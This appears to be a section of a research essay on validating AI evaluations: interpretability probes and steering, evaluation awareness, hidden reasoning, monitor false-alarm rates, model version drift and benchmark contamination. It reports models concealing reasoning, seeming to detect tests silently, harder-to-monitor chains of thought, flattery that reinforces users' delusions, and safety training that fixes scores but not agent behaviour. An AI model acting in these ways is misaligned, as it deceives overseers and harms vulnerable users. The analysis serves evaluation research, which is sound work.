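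Feature labels can also mislead. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how a feature labelled "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or even on text with no logical connection to God. Anthropic's "fake or suspicious content" feature could similarly activate on text that is neither fake nor suspicious.

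Single neurons may let researchers work without labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by looking at the text that activated them and at what they added to a model's output. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but steered models about as well as trained methods. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron signals in one large open model have a single main function. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important result but doubts that it means researchers will soon understand models fully. Researchers still have to decide what each neuron does and test that description.

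### Activations that may never occur naturally

Steering can put a model into a state that no prompt would produce. When Feng and colleagues steered all 64 layers of QwQ-32B in a trial run, the model wrote nonsense. When they steered six layers, it wrote coherently at moderate strengths and incoherently at higher ones. Incoherent text is a clear warning, but even when the text is coherent, the model might never reach the altered activations without steering.

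Anthropic checked this by looking for the same pattern without steering. It collected ten responses to each of 100 honeypots from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version mentioned a test so often that too few other responses were left to analyse. Among responses that did not mention a test, the activity of four awareness features predicted whether the model had behaved well, though only slightly better than chance. Activations from the prompt alone also predicted this, but even more weakly. The features therefore seem to matter in ordinary runs, but they explain only a small part of the variation in the model's behaviour, much less than steering alone would have suggested.

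Intervening on random neurons can also change a probe's score. Holding 30,000 random neurons in QwQ-32B at fixed values lowered its awareness score on prompts by 1.07 points, while doing the same to the selected neurons lowered it by 1.98. More than half of the apparent reduction in awareness could therefore have come from disturbing so many neurons at once.

### Reasoning that stays unwritten

A model's written reasoning is its closest equivalent to a think-aloud report, but the blackmail and hint experiments showed that it can leave out what drove the answer. This problem may be growing. Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies model internals, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought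 is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate a model's activations into ordinary language. The method trains two copies of a model together. The first turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Both are rewarded according to how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals. Anthropic used these descriptions in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so.

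This method needs no labels for "test" and "real use", so it can find things nobody thought to look for. But the training rewards descriptions for helping to rebuild the activations and does not directly reward them for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt. A psychologist would be equally cautious about a think-aloud report, but could not check it against the activity that produced it.

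### Who can run these studies

Probes and steering require access to activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders for their best models. Independent researchers can study open models, but the Llama and Claude results disagree, which shows how risky it is to apply conclusions from one model to another. For a closed model, they usually have to trust the company's choice of directions, strengths and tests. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws that would place independent evaluators inside AI companies with access like that of employees, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Such access would help here only if the evaluators could run their own experiments on the model's internals.

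### Anthropic's position in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to explain fully how neural networks work. In the December update, Lindsey explains that this has proved difficult and that the team now focuses on work that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier. Translating activations into text is proving easier, and Anthropic already bases some monitors on tools that do this, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

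A rough calculation shows how demanding that standard is. Suppose a model hides a harmful plan in one of every 10,000 runs, and a monitor catches 90% of them but raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless runs. In a million runs, it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful plans and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 112 would be real. Blocking every flagged run would mostly stop harmless work, and ten harmful plans would still get through. The same monitor would be very useful for choosing which runs people should read, because harmful plans would be about 90 times as common in flagged runs as in runs overall.

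## Comparisons between model versions

A monitor that works on one model version may fail on the next, so the developer has to check it again after each release. Tests of people stay valid much longer. An employer who validated a hiring test on 500 applicants five years ago can usually still use it, because this year's applicants come from much the same population. The employer is relying on measurement invariance, which means that the questions work the same way for both groups.

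Developers deliberately change the process that produces a new model version, and Lin warns that a test does not automatically stay valid when the respondent changes.

### Which evidence lapses

How much validation evidence an evaluator loses depends on what the developer changed.

| What the developer changes | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Probe directions, steering results and measured rates of behaviour | Expert judgement that the items cover the property |
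| Training data | Evidence that the model has not seen the items | Results on items that nobody has published |
| Safety training | Agreement between test scores and behaviour in real use | Capability scores, if the model still tries |
| System prompt | Rates measured under the old instructions | Probe directions, since the weights stay the same |

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer puts in the context before the user's first message. A full release usually needs new evidence of every kind except expert judgement about the items, because new data and new safety training change the weights.

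Changes to the system around a model can affect its behavior even when the weights stay the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists examples such as changes to safety filters, tools and the rules that decide which model answers a request, and notes that current regulation mostly concerns the weights. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports long conversations with GPT-4o in which a simulated user drifted into delusions or conspiracy theories. The model flattered the user or reinforced the delusion nearly twice as much through the API that researchers normally use as in the ChatGPT app. OpenAI offers that API to help researchers study how the app behaves.

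The reasoning setting can also hide a change in the weights. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained copies of a small open model on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, a model trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful behaved like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the models behaved steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A developer who validates a model with reasoning on therefore needs new evidence before offering a cheaper mode without it. Larger models may not show the same pattern.

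### How much versions have changed

The best-known early comparison is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It tested whether the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could tell if a number was prime, using 1,000 numbers, half of them prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

About 24 of the 33 points that GPT-4 lost came from an instruction that had stopped working, so the model had not necessarily become worse at mathematics. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step. The March version wrote about 638 characters per answer. The June version wrote about four and called nearly every number composite, which scores about 50% when half the numbers are prime. The same prompt was therefore testing careful reasoning in March but quick guessing in June. Without the instruction,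 the score fell from 59.6% to 51.0%, a drop of about 9 points.

Those two versions had dates in their names, so researchers could choose between them. With many other model names, researchers can't choose the version. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" referred to ten successive documented releases over nineteen months. They also examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, and none gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the model tested in the company's published safety evaluation. This is more the companies' choice than a technical limit, because the hosting company Replicate already labels each model with a code computed from its contents.

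Kirgis and colleagues saw the effect of such a change when they tested OpenAI's "gpt-5-chat-latest" in October 2025 and compared the results with an August run of the benchmark on which they had based their study. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed in two months. The name refers to whichever version is latest, so neither result was necessarily wrong, but anyone who relied on the August figures in October would have been misled.

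Even a dated model name may not guarantee consistent results. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked a dated version of GPT-4.1 to decide how much to invest in a start-up. The model made 5,400 decisions in September 2025 and another 5,400 a year later, with identical prompts. The founders differed only in name, pronouns and university. Founders from elite universities received more money both times, but their advantage fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. An advantage for French names over white American ones disappeared.

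A joint test of nine such effects found a significant change (p = 0.005), but no single effect passed the stricter test that treated founders' names as the cases, so the evidence is for a change in the overall pattern. That evidence is also incomplete, because the 2025 records show which model Facchini's software requested but not which one the service reported using. A repeat five weeks after the second round gave nearly the same results for GPT-4.1, which suggests the year's change was more than ordinary variation. But Claude Fable 5.1's elite advantage rose from 0.71 to 0.88 over the same five weeks, so a single repeat is a weak guide to how much a model normally varies.

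Facchini also compared four models with their successors and found significant differences in every pair. DeepSeek's older model favored elite founders mainly by giving them larger sums, about €30,000 more among the founders it funded. In its successor, that gap was about €9,000, but the gap in how often the two groups received funding had grown from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the sums would have concluded that the bias had shrunk. In three of the four comparisons, including this one, the two models were also tested a year apart, while the OpenAI models were tested on the same day.

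These results raise a problem for rules that treat an audit as valid for a fixed period. New York City requires an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools and accepts the result for up to a year. The model providers that Facchini studied promise at most six months' notice of a change, so the model behind a hiring tool could change before the audit expires.

### Separating a change from noise

Kaplan recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model and should find no difference. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 4 of 1,000 questions before an update and 9 of 1,000 after it. The rate has more than doubled, from 0.4% to 0.9%, but the standard error of the difference is

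√(0.004 × 0.996 / 1,000 + 0.009 × 0.991 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0036

or 0.36 points. The rise of 0.5 points could easily be chance. A null test would also pick up variation that this formula leaves out, such as an inconsistent grader.

A report that finds no change should state how large a change it could have missed. In this example, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 1.2 points, so the data are compatible with a quadrupling of the harmful rate. Kaplan found that most of the noise came from the models' answers rather than the AI grader, so asking more questions helped more than improving the grader.

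### Test items that reach the next generation

A pupil who looks up a word after a vocabulary test may do better next time, but this does not help next year's pupils. By contrast, although a fresh run of a model retains nothing from the last test, published questions and solutions can enter the training data of the next version, which then has the benefit of practice before it first takes the test.

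*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an audit of the model Kimi K3.1 on a set of agent tasks with hidden grading rules. In 23.3% of attempts, K3.1 stated some of those rules as if they were part of its instructions, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the auditors changed a task to contradict a hidden rule, K3.1 kept following the old rule. A smaller replication found apparent leaks on 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) for K3.1 Pro and on one (1.6%) for K3. On a task to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro could list the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. A model might guess a conventional vocal range, but guessing is a poor explanation for K3.1 following a rule that its instructions contradicted.

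*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also studied four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. After answering one test question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with the official solutions. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first place to last.

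This is strong evidence that the model had seen the tests, but the adjusted score is too low to be a fair estimate of its ability. Its HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.66% because only six of the 164 problems had not leaked, and it solved all six. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it solved about 92% of the leaked items and 86% of the rest. That gap suggests some inflation, but much less than the adjusted score's drop from 91% to 17%. Some of the remaining items may also have leaked without showing up in the model's output.

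Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, are less worried about rankings. They treat contamination as a failure of measurement invariance, because a model that has seen an item is more likely to answer it correctly than an equally able model that has not. They ranked 47 public models on original test items and again on reworded ones. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The models had apparently benefited from contamination to a similar degree.

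Successive versions are less likely to have had equal exposure to a test. If the test came out after the older version was trained but before the newer one was, only the newer one could have learned from it. Xiao and Cheng also studied mostly older models, from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and their own experiment shows that unequal exposure can distort a ranking. A model that researchers had deliberately trained on GSM8K's test items fell 17 places when the ranking switched to reworded items.

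OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a widely used programming test that reached this point. All the leading models the company checked could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. The obvious remedy is to write new items for each generation, but this makes old and new scores hard to compare unless researchers also give the new items to the old version. They can do that as long as they can still run the old version, because a stored model does not change, whereas nobody can give a new exam to the pupils of ten years ago as they were then.

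### A correlation based on six models

Criterion validity is especially hard to establish across model versions because there are so few of them. For example, OpenAI saw a link between scores in its warnings test and behaviour in real use, but it had data from only six models. With so few, even a correlation of 0.8, which would be remarkably high for a hiring test, would be a very uncertain estimate.

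Correlations have lopsided margins of error, so statisticians first convert them to a different scale:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For r = 0.8, z is about 1.10. Its standard error is 1/√(n − 3), or about 0.58 for six models, so the 95% interval for z is 1.10 ± 1.96 × 0.58, or about −0.03 to 2.23. Converted back, the interval for the correlation is about −0.03 to 0.98, so the test could predict real use almost perfectly or not at all. An employer who found the same correlation among 50 workers would have an interval from 0.67 to 0.88.

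The formula also assumes that the six models are independent. If several come from one developer and share data and training methods, they may provide only as much information as, say, four independent models. The interval would then run from about −0.70 to above 0.99.

Release dates alone can create a correlation between test scores and real behaviour. If developers improve both with every release, and each correlates at 0.9 with the release date, the two will correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 even if they have nothing else in common. Similarly, shoe size and reading skill correlate among children of different ages because both increase with age. A better study would compare models released at about the same time, or check whether the test predicts which models behave better than others of their generation.

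### Research on why versions differ

Release dates also complicate research on training. Newer model families need much less computing power than older ones to reach the same benchmark score. König and colleagues warn that the improvement may come from better model designs or from training data that increasingly resembles the benchmarks. Both changed over the same years, so calendar time is a confounder, something that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. One group of researchers tried to correct for this by giving old and new models the same extra training on the test task before comparing them. König and colleagues point out that this changes what the comparison measures, because the scores now also depend on how well each model adapts to new training.

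In an ideal experiment, researchers would train the new model twice, once with a single change and once without it. Few can afford this, so they use three cheaper approaches.

| Approach | Example | Main threat to validity |
|---|---|---|
| Small stand-in models | Try a new data mix on a model with 1 billion parameters before training one with 90 billion | External: the effect may be different in the large model |
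| Comparison of public models | Relate developers' published training choices to benchmark scores | Internal: models that differ in one choice usually differ in others |
| Variation within one training run | Compare how well a model remembers documents that it did and did not train on | Internal: training on one document changes the weights that process all the others |

Stand-ins can work very well. In one case, researchers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. Such predictions have mostly succeeded for a model's average error in predicting text, which changes smoothly with size. They are less reliable for benchmark scores, and they often fail when the training data changes. A stand-in also can't reveal a behaviour that appears only in larger models. This seriously limits the use of stand-ins in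 safety evaluations, where a developer may most want to know about behaviours that earlier models were too weak to show.

Comparisons within one training run avoid the problem of size because they use the large model itself. But they require many similar units, such as documents, that the researcher can treat separately. Training a model on one document can change how it handles another, so the treatments may not stay separate. The method also can't be used to study a system prompt or a new kind of safety training, because these affect the whole model at once.

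### Training the same model many times

Researchers could get something closer to a human population by training many models with the same recipe. Twenty training runs with different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of examples, would give a random sample of the models that the recipe can produce. Researchers could also add new safety data to ten randomly chosen runs and estimate its average effect, as in an experiment on people.

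Suppose that scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points between training runs that differ only in their random seed, and that a developer trains one model with new safety data and one without it. The difference between their scores has a standard error of 3 × √2 ≈ 4.2 points from the seeds alone, so a gain of 5 points would be weak evidence that the data helped. With ten runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference between the average scores falls to 3 × √(2/10) ≈ 1.3 points.

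The 20 runs would also cost about 20 times as much as one. This is affordable for small models, but training a leading model even once takes tens of thousands of specialised processors. Training one base model and repeating only the later stages, such as safety training, is cheaper but leaves out the variation from the base model. If the base contributes a variance of 6 and the later stages contribute 3, the total standard deviation is √9 = 3 points, but a researcher who repeated only the later stages would measure only √3 ≈ 1.7 points.

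Even a full set of 20 training runs would represent only one recipe. Next year's model will come from a different recipe, so it will not be a 21st draw from the same population. Retraining is therefore a good way to test claims about training methods, but it does not keep validation evidence applicable for longer.

### Findings about people also expire

One objection is that psychology has the same problem but more time to deal with it. Kenneth Gergen argued in 1973 that findings in social psychology largely describe their own period, partly because people may act differently once they hear about a finding. In 1975 Lee Cronbach, who had helped develop the concept of construct validity 20 years earlier, wrote that generalisations become less accurate over time and can end up describing only the past.

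Average performance on intelligence tests rose by about three IQ points per decade in many countries during much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. If a publisher had set the average at 100 and left the test alone for 20 years, the average person would have scored about 106. Publishers deal with the rise by testing a new sample every decade or two. In 2004, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues found that measurement invariance failed between generations, so part of the rise may not have been a rise in intelligence.

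The speed of change alone makes a large practical difference. A shift of three IQ points is a fifth of a standard deviation, and a test publisher has ten years to notice it. Of the four models that Facchini tested in September 2025, only one was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. A study that takes 18 months to compare test scores with real use may finish after the model is no longer available.

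The models' shared lineage partly supports the objection, because it gives versions some of the continuity that human populations have. Facchini found an advantage for elite founders in all 16 sets of results, from five developers' models, although its size and form changed. The advantage probably persisted because all the models learned from similar text about investors. If so, the five developers' results are not independent confirmations. If developers started to filter that text or train against the bias, the pattern could disappear from all their models within a generation.

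Deliberate redesign is harder to explain as a difference in speed. A developer can find the items that a model failed and train the next version until it passes them. Schools teach to the test, and Gergen's readers may change their behaviour, but nobody designs the next generation of pupils to correct the last generation's wrong answers. Training on failed items may fix the behaviour or only the score. In one case, standard safety training made a misbehaving model behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Training against a safety test can stop its score from predicting the behaviour it is supposed to predict, whereas intelligence tests continued to predict school grades as average scores rose (the Flynn effect).

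An evaluator can reasonably expect a pattern found in many developers' models to appear in the next version, and can check for it with a short test. But if the developer has used a safety score as a training target, the evaluator needs new evidence from real use, even if the new version comes out only a month after the old one.
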